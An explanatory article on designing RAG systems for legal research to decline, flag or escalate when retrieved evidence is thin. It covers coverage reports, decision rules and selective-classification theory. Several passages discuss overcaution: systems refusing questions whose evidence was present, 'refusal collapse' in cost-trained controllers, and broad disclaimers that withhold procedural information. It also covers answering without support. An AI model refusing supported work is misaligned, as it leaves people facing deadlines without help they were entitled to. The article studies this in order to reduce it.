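# Designing abstention into retrieval-based language model systems for high-stakes professional use

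## How retrieval-based systems answer and why they rarely decline

A retrieval-based language model system answers questions from a document collection. A retriever searches the collection and returns a few passages, and a language model, called the generator, uses them to write the answer. Engineers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Researchers at Facebook AI described it in 2020. *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, Johnston's introduction for lawyers, explains that it suits legal work because good databases of statutes, cases and regulations already exist, and adding a new judgment to a database is far easier than retraining a model. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research, both sell assistants built this way.

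Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer because there isn't adequate support for one. Lawyers do this routinely; a junior associate who finds nothing on point tells the partner. Vendors have promised that their software will do the same. Casetext, a legal technology company that Thomson Reuters bought, advertised in 2023 that it had limited its assistant to answer from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all" (quoted in *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 test of such products by Magesh, Surani and colleagues). The basic design of a retrieval-based system has no component that could enforce that limit.

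### One question, from search to answer

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give a good test case in which someone who has lost a federal civil suit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a general limit of 30 days in civil cases, subject to exceptions. This person has 60 days, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows that long when one of the parties is the United States or one of its agencies (Fourth Circuit, *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right*, 2026).

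Before any question arrives, software splits every document into passages, called chunks, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The database stores each passage's text, source and embedding, as *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes. When a question comes in, the same embedding model converts it into an embedding, and the retriever looks for the passages whose embeddings are nearest. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) writes this step as a function, R(x, C) → Z, in which the retriever R takes a question x and a collection C and returns a set Z of K passages, where K is much smaller than the size of the collection. K is commonly five or ten. The system then puts the K passages and the question into one prompt, and the generator writes an answer.

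Each of these steps can lose the right answer. Splitting, for example, can separate a rule from its exceptions. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, used passages of 500 characters, or a few sentences, as their baseline. The 30-day paragraph of Rule 4 begins by excepting three other provisions, so a cut straight after it leaves a passage that gives the deadline and cites the three provisions but doesn't include their text. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, tested an ordinary splitter on statutes. On India's Code of Criminal Procedure, 7.7% of its cuts fell on a section boundary, and it preserved none of the cross-references they had documented. Their own splitter, which keeps provisions whole and copies in the text they refer to, did far better on both measures, as expected of a method built for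 them. They tested only retrieval, so it is still unknown how many wrong answers the bad cuts cause.

Embedding similarity tracks wording and topic, so a system can rank a passage highly even if it doesn't apply to the question. The question here mentions 30 days, a government body and an appeal. So does Rule 4(b)(1)(B), but that rule gives the government 30 days to appeal in a criminal case and has no bearing on this one. Legal collections contain many such similar passages. When Reuter and colleagues searched a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document.

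Suppose the top five retrieved passages include the 30-day paragraph but miss the 60-day one. The generator writes something like "Yes, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the notice of appeal is due within 30 days." The rule and the citation are real, but the answer is wrong, and someone reading it on day 40 would give up an appeal they still had 20 days to file.

### Why nothing in the chain signals a gap

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a semantic search returns its top passages even when the answer is not in the collection. A web cache, by contrast, reports a miss when it lacks a page. If the system held only state court rules, the Veterans Affairs question would still return five ranked passages about appeal deadlines.

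The obvious fix is a minimum similarity score, below which the system reports that it found nothing. That should work for questions far from the collection's subject, but it is likely to fail on unanswerable questions about that subject. Chen and colleagues tested a cruder measure than embeddings, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage. It separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.573 against unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage. Professional questions are presumably closer to the second kind, since people usually ask a specialist collection about its own subject.

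A passage is relevant if it concerns the subject of the question, but it supports an answer only if the answer follows from it for the facts, court and date at issue. Similarity measures relevance at best, and in law, relevant passages often fail to support an answer. Magesh and colleagues note that the applicable rule varies by jurisdiction and period, and that similar-sounding text from the right place and time may still not apply if some special condition is unmet. Passages on the right topic may also contain no answer, or answer only part of the question. Sometimes the answer depends on facts scattered over several passages, and if one is missing, the rest do not support the answer.

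The generator could in principle catch the shortfall, but it often fails to, partly because it can also draw on what Johnston calls parametric memory, the facts and patterns encoded in its parameters during training. A fluent answer doesn't show which sentences came from this memory and which came from the passages. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may have trained on far more text about a general rule (here, thirty days) than about its exception, and may follow its training over the passages.

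Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that the generator in the basic design also cannot pause to request missing information, because retrieval has already finished. Newer "agentic" systems remove this obstacle by letting the model decide when to search again and with what words. But every extra search also returns the passages nearest to its query, so the system still needs a way to tell when the evidence is too thin to support an answer.

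Researchers disagree about how to score a correct answer that came from the model's memory. Training methods that reward correct outcomes give credit for it, which Chen and colleagues object to. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores it as a violation. Its test includes 18 questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the collection, and any attempt to answer one loses points, even if the answer is correct. The reasoning is that a system that answers from memory when its memory is good will also do so when its memory is bad. The penalty seems harsh for casual use but right for a lawyer who has to cite the source.

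Telling the generator to decline does not reliably make it do so. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 generators to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but on questions with insufficient evidence the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the time. All 12 were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the best commercial models. However, *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) reports notable difficulty even for systems built on GPT-5. Other experiments suggest that models decline less often when given passages to work from.

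### The failures a lawyer may meet

The best-known failure is the invented case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compiles over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and gives the example of a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada who cited the nonexistent "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". Judges have sanctioned lawyers for such filings. Invented cases are also the easiest failure to catch, since a lookup exposes them, and retrieval should make them rarer by giving the generator real cases.

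When a system cites a real case for a proposition it does not support, the error takes longer to find because someone has to read the case. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described the Supreme Court as holding in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. An answer based on overturned law can look just as credible. Lexis+ AI presented the rule of *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as good law and supported it with a citation to *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

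Systems can also apply law that does not hold in the relevant jurisdiction. In 2024, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered yes when asked whether a domestic-violence restraining order can bar someone from buying a firearm in the Fifth Circuit. The article it cited described a federal ban but also reported that the Fifth Circuit had held the ban unconstitutional, which was the law there at the time. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) groups jurisdiction errors with errors about the rank of legal authorities, such as using a local regulation to override a higher-ranking statute. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) records an answer that treated the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as binding law.

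An answer to only part of the question is harder to spot than any of these. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), by a team that audits such systems at JPMorgan Chase, describes a hypothetical research assistant that summarises a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the lead news story but leaves out the new projections and recorded dissents in the same collection. Every sentence is faithful to its source, so a test that compares the answer with the retrieved passages doesn't detect the omission. Even "60 days" is incomplete if the person has filed a timely motion for a new trial, because under Rule 4(a)(4) the period then starts when the court disposes of the motion. Scoring rules can also hide the problem. Magesh and colleagues, for instance, coded partly responsive answers as correct.

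Abstaining when evidence is lacking cannot prevent all of these failures. A check on the evidence could catch the missing jurisdiction, and probably the missing part of an answer, but not a generator's misreading of the right case in its prompt. Magesh and colleagues looked for the causes of each hallucinated answer (one with a false statement or a false claim of support) by comparing it with the documents the product displayed. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of those answers from Westlaw's tool and 28% from Lexis+ AI, where poor retrieval contributed to 47%. The categories overlap, the products date from 2024, and the researchers could not see exactly which text the generator received. Even so, an evidence check would probably have helped Lexis+ AI considerably more than Westlaw's tool.

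### Answer, flag or escalate

The literature often uses "abstention" for both declining to answer for lack of evidence and refusing harmful requests. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines the term broadly, so that a model should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if its confidence is too low, or if the question or the response conflicts with human values, which includes harmful requests. Refusing those requests is a matter of policy, and adding documents to the collection would not change it. A system that abstains for lack of evidence, however, should answer once the missing rule is added.

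Published tests count more than outright refusals as abstention, which affects how their results should be read. Magesh and colleagues use "refusal" for any response that gives no answer or an irrelevant one. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count an expression of high uncertainty as abstention, which could include a heavily caveated answer.

A system can respond to the Veterans Affairs question in three basic ways. It can answer that the deadline is 60 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(B). It can flag, which means giving the same answer with a specific warning about what is unsupported or needs checking. Here the warning would be that nothing in the file shows whether anyone has moved for a new trial, and that such a motion would shift the start date. Or it can escalate, passing the question to a named person or queue, such as the firm's docketing clerk, instead of answering it.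 A general notice that AI makes mistakes does not count as a flag, because it does not identify anything the reader could check. Escalation differs from a bare "no answer found" because someone receives the question. Taranukhin and Shwartz use a finer list (answer, narrow, ask, warn, correct a false premise, abstain) and allow combinations, so one response may narrow the claim about the deadline and ask for the missing fact.

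A system can give a wrong answer when it should have declined, or decline even though the needed evidence was present, which is called a false abstention. A false abstention gives no help to a person facing a deadline. For each of six legal questions, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three replies, one of which was a broad refusal or disclaimer. They concluded that broad refusal is no solution because it withholds procedural information the rules support. They wrote the replies by hand to test a scoring scheme, so the exercise doesn't show how often real systems refuse this way.

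The same system can both answer questions without enough evidence and decline questions when it has enough. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen model that Chen and colleagues tested, answered 53.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence and refused 29.7% of those with enough. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a system with embedding search answered four of the five questions that had no answer in the document and declined 11 whose answers were there. Five questions is a small sample, but the pattern is the same. Making a system more cautious across the board reduces the first error but increases the second, so reducing both requires the system to judge the evidence better.

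### The several meanings of coverage

"Coverage" has several largely unrelated meanings in discussions of these systems. Research on selective answering uses it for the share of questions a system answers. Joshi and colleagues use "retrieval coverage problem" for the gap between the documents the retriever returns and those the collection contains. Singh and colleagues sometimes use "coverage" for whether any passage contains a whole provision after the text is split. A salesperson who says that a product covers Texas means that its database includes Texas material.

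*Corpus coverage* means that the collection holds the kind of material the question needs, such as the right jurisdiction and period. *Evidence coverage* means that the retrieved passages support every part of an answer. *Answer rate* is the share of questions the system answers. If the collection holds only state rules, the Veterans Affairs question fails on corpus coverage, and searching again will not help. If it holds the federal rules but the system retrieves only the 30-day paragraph, corpus coverage is fine but evidence coverage fails, so a second search might well succeed. A system that replies "30 days" in both cases has an answer rate of 100%, even though coverage failed both times.

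## Designs for reporting coverage and choosing between answering, flagging and escalating

An engineer can make the retrieval component return a coverage report along with the passages, to help distinguish a missing collection from a failed search. The report is a structured record of what the system searched, what it found and what is missing. A separate decision layer uses the report to choose whether to answer, flag, search again, ask the user or escalate, and the generator writes an answer only if that choice allows one. There seems to be no agreed format for the report, but published prototypes, mostly from 2026, supply nearly all the fields a law firm would need.

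### The fields of a coverage report

To report coverage, a system first splits the question into parts. *PCG-RAG* (2026), a design for complex web questions, prompts a model to list sub-questions in order of dependency and give each a status. "Supported" means that the chosen sources establish the complete answer. "Provisional" means that the model has a plausible candidate but hasn't checked some condition in the question. The model records that condition in a field called "missing", and the next search targets it. In the Veterans Affairs example, a system that had found only the 30-day paragraph would mark "30 days" as provisional and record as missing whether that limit holds when a federal agency is a party.

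Such a plan covers only the parts that the model lists. If the model omits exceptions for federal agencies, the plan will still look complete. The model's memory from training is a poor source for the answer, but it can help find these gaps, because even uncertain recall of an exception is reason enough to run a search.

The system then lists the collections it searched, with the jurisdictions and dates each one holds. Search results can't supply this information, so someone has to keep an inventory, which can be very simple. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a tax-compliance system with 298 documents: 145 from the Internal Revenue Service, 85 from California's tax authority and 68 from New York's. That list would be enough to show that a question about Oregon income tax falls outside the collection.

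*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) says that legal databases commonly store one date per provision and treat it as both the date of registration and the date of legal effect. A single date is not enough for retroactive laws, official corrections or laws that take effect some time after publication. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) specifies a data model that avoids the problem. Each version of a provision carries the dates of its formal validity, optionally the separate dates on which it applies, and identifiers for the legislative act that created it and the act that ended it. A system can then tell that a version is out of date even when the collection doesn't hold its replacement.

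The right version of a legal provision is the one in force on the date of the facts, which may not be the newest. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August made such orders lawful. The paper's system extracts the date of the facts from the question and searches only the versions in force on that date. On 113 questions that depended on an older version of a provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right conclusion 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search, and 79% or 81% with the two date-filtered designs. A language model wrote these questions and put a date in each. A real client's email may mention several dates, and choosing the one that matters can itself be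 a legal question.

For each part of the question, the report then lists the evidence on both sides. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps two sets of passages, one supporting a claim and one refuting it, each short enough for a person to inspect, and marks the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a medical system, writes an evidence report with conflicts and source identifiers before it picks an answer. In law, a conflict may come from the rules themselves rather than a retrieval error. De Martim argues that the system should show a conflict that someone has raised and no authority has resolved, but leave detecting such conflicts to legal curators or authorities.

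The system should record whether each authority is still good law in a separate field. For cases, it can get this from a citator, a database that records how later decisions treated a case. The field needs an "unknown" value, which the system should never treat as good. A later law can also repeal an earlier one implicitly, by being incompatible with it without mentioning it. De Martim proposes that the system flag these conflicts for a person unless an authority has already recognised the repeal.

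The coverage report should also include failed searches. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026), a model lists information gaps, conflicts and unproductive search directions, and the system uses all three to write the next query. A human reviewer who later receives the question can use the same list to avoid repeating those searches.

Legal questions also depend on the client's facts, which no collection of statutes contains. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built SPEC to handle missing facts, using the Colorado labour department's guidance on unemployment benefits. One model call extracts a checklist of legal requirements without assessing the claim. Another compares each item with the facts of the claim and marks it as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed. A supervisory call then reviews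 these assessments and can overturn them. If a critical item remains unaddressed, the system returns "inconclusive" and lists the facts still needed.

On 250 questions, 56% of which lacked a critical fact, SPEC was right on 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. Four commercial systems with an ordinary prompt recognised an average of 15% of the incomplete cases. More explicit instructions, including one to withhold a decision when facts were missing, raised GPT 5.2's score on those cases from 30% to 90%, but its score on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. SPEC's accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70% when the researchers merged its separate review with the fact check, so keeping the two steps separate seems to matter. However, every system had the right legal materials, so the test did not cover missing law. SPEC takes its checklist from the documents it retrieves, so if a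 statute is absent from the collection, the checklist will omit its requirements.

Collections, dates and later treatment are looked up in a database, so these fields are as reliable as that database. Models assess whether a passage supports part of the answer, but their accuracy is uneven. A report should therefore show which entries came from a database and which from a model.

### Rules for acting on the report

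A decision layer for legal research could apply the following rules in order.

1. If the question lacks a fact that determines where to search, such as the state, ask for it.
2. If a part lacks support but the collection holds the right kind of material, search again for that part, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. If the law is clear but the result turns on a fact that only the user knows, ask for it, or give the answer for each possibility.
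4. If every part has support from authority in force for the right place and date, answer.
5. If some parts have that support and hold up without the others, answer those and flag what is missing.
6. In all other cases, escalate and attach the report.

A firm may also want some questions to go to a person however good the evidence looks. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) would check each source's jurisdiction, effective date, type and later treatment, and would also factor the severity of the impact into routing. A working system can be much cruder. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency with four tiers: templated replies for routine matters, a single search and answer for most questions, a larger model for hard cases, and handoff to a person. Fixed rules intercept some questions, including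 requests for live data, before they reach a model.

Asking the user is difficult because people without lawyers often leave out material facts, and models tend to fill the gaps themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed a value for an omitted fact and went on to answer 41.1% of the time.

Noticing a gap and asking a good question about it are also separate skills. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, includes a test of noticing. In one item, a goat injures two farmhands, and the model should notice that the question omits both the state and the goat's owner. *LexPilot* (2026) tests asking, with consultations about Chinese civil cases in which the prompt requires the model to ask something. Given up to two rounds, the best model, Claude Opus 5, still failed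 in 25.83% of consultations to ask a question that was both relevant and answerable from the facts of the case. A checklist like SPEC's should help, because the system can turn an unaddressed item almost directly into a question. For example, if a deadline depends on whether anyone has moved for a new trial, the system can ask whether anyone has.

Carta, which runs a law firm that serves private funds and relies heavily on AI, claims that a system can detect a vague question from its search results. According to its engineer Thomas Barillot, results for a clear question cluster around one topic, while results are more scattered for a vague instruction such as "check compliance exposure" or a request that spans several topics. When the results are scattered, the system could ask for detail or broaden its search. The interview with Barillot, published on Carta's website, gives no figures and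 describes use in production as the next step.

A partial answer is safe only when the supported part doesn't depend on the missing part. A general rule nearly always depends on its exceptions, as with the 30-day deadline. But if someone asks for a filing deadline and a filing fee, the system can give the deadline and leave the fee question unanswered. *PCG-RAG* records the dependencies between parts in its plan, so the decision layer can check them before releasing a partial answer.

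### An invented example: the nurse's non-compete clause

Everything in this example is invented, including the statute and the case. In October 2026 a lawyer asks whether a non-compete clause that a nurse signed in March 2019 is enforceable against her in State A. The system splits the question into parts, searches, and produces this report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Collections searched | State A code, business title; appellate decisions from States A and B, 2010 to August 2026 |
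| Relevant material not held | State A code, health professions title |
| Date of the facts | March 2019 (signing); date of departure unknown |
| Part 1: State A's general rule on non-competes | Provisional. Found Section 12, which allows clauses of up to two years, in the version in force from July 2014 to June 2018. |
| Part 2: any later change that reaches existing contracts | Unsupported |
| Part 3: any special rule for nurses or other health workers | Unsupported |
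| Other authority found | *Harlow v. Penn* (State B, 2021), which enforced a clause against a sales manager |
| Status of authorities | Section 12: a 2018 act ended this version, and the collection lacks the new text. *Harlow*: no negative treatment on record; not binding in State A |
| Conflicts | None found, but there is only one State A source |
| Failed searches | "Section 12 as amended 2018"; "nurse non-compete"; "health worker restrictive covenant" |

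A basic system would rank the old Section 12 and *Harlow* highest, and would probably write, with real citations to both, that the clause is enforceable if it lasts no more than two years.

The decision layer proceeds differently. The question names the state, so there is no need to ask for it. The system has already searched again for the 2018 text and found nothing. More searches for a rule on nurses are unlikely to help, because the title most likely to contain one isn't in the collection. Asking the lawyer for more facts would be premature, since nobody can tell whether the nurse's pay or her reason for leaving matters until someone has read the current statute. There is also no part of the answer that holds up alone. The old text predates the contract, and the State B case doesn't bind a court in State A. The system therefore escalates, and the lawyer sees this:

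> **This question can't be answered yet** because the collection does not contain the necessary law. It has State A's non-compete statute (Section 12) only as it stood until June 2018, before your client signed, so the old version should not be relied on. It does not include State A's statutes on health professions, which may have a separate rule for nurses. Dana Ruiz in the research library has your question and will reply by 4 p.m. tomorrow. If you have a deadline before then, you can call her on extension 214.

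Dana Ruiz, the reviewer, sees something closer to a work order:

> R. Okafor in the employment group asks whether a non-compete clause signed in March 2019 is enforceable against a nurse in State A. Please find (1) Section 12 as in force in March 2019, (2) any later amendment, and whether it reaches existing contracts, and (3) any State A rule on non-competes for nurses or other health workers. So far the system has found the 2014–2018 version of Section 12, which is superseded, and *Harlow v. Penn*, a 2021 State B case that is not binding. It has already run three searches of the State A business title and appellate decisions. The collection does not hold the health professions title. If the statute makes it relevant, please ask the lawyer when and why the nurse left, and what she earned.

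The lawyer's message mentions the old statute because a lawyer who found it alone might take it for current law. The reviewer's version contains no draft answer because there is nothing reliable to draft from, and a fluent draft might steer her towards the two-year rule. Giving a named person and a reply time only works if the firm has staffed the queue.

The system could act differently if the collection held the 2019 text of Section 12 and every later amendment, and lacked only the health professions title. It could then give the general rule, flag that it could not check for an exception for nurses, and name the title to look in. That would be reasonable for a lawyer who can check the title in ten minutes. For the nurse herself, escalation would still be safer, because she may not know how to check and the missing exception could reverse the answer.

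### Declining on a similarity score

Shanivendra's tax system uses far less information to decide whether to answer. After an ordinary embedding search, it compares the top similarity score with a preset value. If the score is lower, the system declines, explains in plain language that the evidence is insufficient, and may show the closest passages with the reason they fall short. If the score is high enough, a small language model (Llama 3.2 3B) writes an answer in which every paragraph must cite a document, page and passage. An automatic check rejects answers without proper citations, and the system declines if several attempts fail.

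The paper doesn't give the threshold or a method for setting it, but it reports that the top score exceeded 0.55 for most answerable questions. In a human review of results from 55 test questions, the system correctly declined in 88.0% of the cases where the information was absent. Cited text fully supported the claim 94.5% of the time, and the rate of claims without evidence was 1.8%. Shanivendra doesn't say how many questions the system declined and didn't run it without the threshold, so how much the threshold contributed is unknown.

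This signal needs almost no extra computation, because the search has already produced the score and no other model has to run. It is also transparent, since an auditor can look up the score and the threshold, repeat the search and get the same result. A language model's judgement is harder to reproduce and explain.

But a passage can match a question closely without answering it, and the non-compete question would very probably pass the threshold. The old Section 12 covers the right subject in the right state, and a similarity score doesn't reflect when a statute stopped applying. Because only the top passage counts, a good match on the general rule would also hide the fact that nothing retrieved covers nurses. The citation check wouldn't help either, because the answer would accurately cite a real page of the superseded text. Some answerable questions are also likely to fall below the threshold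 because they describe a problem in everyday words that differ from the statute's.

The threshold is therefore a sensible first filter, but a poor substitute for the rest of the report.

### CRAG, Self-RAG and later designs

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), or CRAG, placed a small trained model between the retriever and the generator to score each passage for relevance, with the aim of improving on raw similarity. If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system extracts the useful parts and answers from them. If all of them score below a lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the passages with web results. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, explains that Self-RAG instead trains the generator to produce special markers that indicate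 when to retrieve and how good the passages are. CRAG's evaluator works with an existing generator, so it avoids this training.

CRAG corrects poor retrieval, but none of its three actions is to decline to answer, and all three end with a call to the generator. Its evaluator also has trouble with passages that are on topic but lack the answer. Yalavarthi rebuilt the system with open components and tested it on 1,385 questions about obscure subjects. It scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for plain retrieval. When the evaluator approved a passage, the answer was right 78.1% of the time. On 40 questions about religion, however, the evaluator usually approved the passages, but only 5.0% of the answers were right. Yalavarthi suggests that these passages were relevant but didn't contain the specific answer. An analysis of nine examples indicated that the evaluator mostly matches names.

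Two further problems would affect legal use. On science questions, the evaluator put 88.3% of cases in the uncertain middle category, apparently because it was trained on questions about people, so it would presumably need retraining for statutes. Falling back on web search is also risky when the answer depends on an old version of the law. In the German tests by Prior and colleagues, web search did markedly better on questions about recent facts than on questions about older facts.

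Later designs also check and correct, but they check more. *AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (2026) uses a corrective loop for medical literature and requires a retrieved passage behind every substantive claim. *SURE-RAG* (2026) compares each claim in an answer with each passage. It decides whether to answer based on how many claims have support, how strong the best support and refutation are, and how much the passages disagree. Its main experiments cover only short answers, and a legal memo with twenty connected claims would be much harder.

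Agentic systems can search repeatedly, but that alone doesn't let them decline to answer. In the formal definition by Mishra and colleagues, the model can retrieve, reason, use a tool or stop, and stopping triggers the final answer. A system built exactly to this definition would search for longer and then answer anyway.

Refusing has to be a separate action, as it is in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). For each question, the controller can refuse immediately, or retrieve two, five or ten passages and choose between an ordinary answer and one that must rely on the passages alone. Adding refusal as an action creates a new way to fail, which the paper calls refusal collapse. If training puts too much weight on saving resources, the controller learns to refuse too often, because refusing uses the fewest resources.

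## The theory of when to decline

Refusal collapse comes from poorly weighing the loss from errors against the loss from declining. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the proper rule for pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs into classes. A system should decline when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from declining.

If a wrong answer does 20 units of harm and declining does 4, then answering has an expected harm of 20q, where q is the chance that the system's answer is wrong. The system should therefore decline when q exceeds 4/20, or 20%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a firm doesn't have to measure either in dollars. If a wrong answer did ten times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 2%.

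For any given error rate, no other rule declines fewer questions. But this result requires the exact value of q, which no real system has.

### Answer rate against error

Many firms would find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to estimate what a wrong answer would cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this as a separate version of the problem, in which the best system answers as many questions as it can while keeping its error rate below a set limit. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) called this kind of prediction selective classification and studied how much accuracy a system gains by answering fewer questions.

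Formally, a selective system is a pair of functions, f and g. For a question x, f(x) is the system's answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. The answer rate is the average of g over all questions. The error rate among answered questions, which research papers call "selective risk", is the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of answers given.

Suppose a firm runs its system on 1,000 questions with known answers, makes it answer all of them, and sorts the results by the system's confidence score. These figures are invented:

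| Confidence | Questions | Wrong answers | Answer rate if the system stops here | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 400 | 8 (2%) | 40% | 2.0% |
| High | 300 | 24 (8%) | 70% | 4.6% |
| Low | 200 | 50 (25%) | 90% | 9.1% |
| Lowest | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100% | 14.2% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the trade-off curve. A better score would put more of the 142 wrong answers in the bottom rows, so the error would fall faster as the system declined more questions. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the error would stay near 14.2% however many questions the system declined. Later experiments measure this trade-off for legal citations.

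With a 5% cap on the average error rate, the firm would answer the top two groups. Chow's rule with a 20% threshold gives the same result, since the third group has a 25% error rate. But a 10% cap would also let in the third group, where each answer has an expected cost of 5 and declining costs only 4. The average can look acceptable because low error rates on easy questions offset high ones on risky questions. A firm that sets a cap should therefore also check the error rate in the lowest-confidence group it answers.

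In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a procedure for capping the error rate. The user chooses an acceptable rate, and the system rejects as many cases as it must to meet that rate with high probability. They tested it on image recognition, where answers are far easier to mark right or wrong than legal memos are.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

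Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining. That suits a system that stops when it declines, but escalation hands the question to a person who may also get it wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, include that person's accuracy in the rule. If deferring carries no penalty of its own and all errors are penalized equally, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow a penalty for deferring, which can vary with the question.

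If e is the reviewer's chance of error, then with the costs above, the system should escalate when 20q is greater than 4 + 20e. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time raises the threshold for q from 20% to 25%, and one who is wrong 15% of the time raises it to 35%. The value of e should be the reviewer's error rate on questions like the one being asked, so the same person could have a low e for employment law and a high one for tax. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for the reviewer having information that the model lacks, such as what is in the client's file.

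When applying the rule, it can be better to train the model together with the part that decides when to defer than to train the model alone and compare its accuracy with a separate estimate of how often the reviewer is right. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a constructed example containing two groups of cases. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither. Joint training can fit it to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. For a law firm, this suggests putting development effort into the questions its reviewers handle worst, which may not be the ones they receive most often.

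Learning such a rule requires examples of the reviewer's decisions paired with the correct answers. Few firms are likely to have many of these, since nobody usually grades a research librarian's replies. The 2020 experiments also used images and short texts, and simulated some of the experts.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats plain abstention as the special case of deferring to a single expert at a constant cost, and extends the theory to several experts with different costs. A firm could use this to decide whether to send a question to a librarian or a partner. The librarian costs less per question but may have a higher error rate when the answer depends on judgement.

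### A worked example with three actions

Flagging adds a third option, in which the reader checks the answer before relying on it. Suppose that:

- a wrong answer that someone relies on costs 20;
- checking a flagged answer costs 1, and the check misses 30% of errors;
- escalation costs 4, and the reviewer is always right.

In this illustrative example, a correct answer carries no loss and an uncaught error carries a loss of 20. If q is the probability that the answer is wrong, answering has an expected loss of 20q. Flagging the answer for a check has an expected loss of 1 + 6q, because the check adds 1 and misses 30% of errors (0.3 × 20q = 6q). Escalating has a loss of 4 regardless of q.

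Answering and flagging have the same expected loss when 20q = 1 + 6q, which gives q = 1/14, or about 7%. Flagging and escalating have the same expected loss when 1 + 6q = 4, which gives q = 50%. So the system should answer when q is below about 7%, flag from there up to 50%, and escalate above that.

The flagging range is this wide only because the check works fairly well. If the check missed 70% of errors, the expected loss from flagging would be 1 + 14q, and the range would narrow to about 17–21%.

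| Chance of error (q) | Answer | Flag, check misses 30% | Flag, check misses 70% | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 4 |

At q = 30%, flagging has the lowest expected loss unless the reader's check is poor, in which case escalation does. If the check misses more than 75% of errors, flagging doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any q. The decision to flag therefore depends heavily on how often real readers catch flagged errors, and studies of people who receive flags give some idea of that rate.

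The boundaries depend even more on the stakes. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 200, as it might for a missed appeal deadline, and the check again misses 30% of errors, the system should answer only when q is below about 0.7% and escalate once q passes 5%. A single threshold for every question would be too strict for questions about filing fees or too loose for questions about appeal deadlines.

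An imperfect reviewer, by contrast, raises the upper boundary. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from escalating rises from 4 to 5. With the other losses at their original values, flagging then has the lowest expected loss up to 67%.

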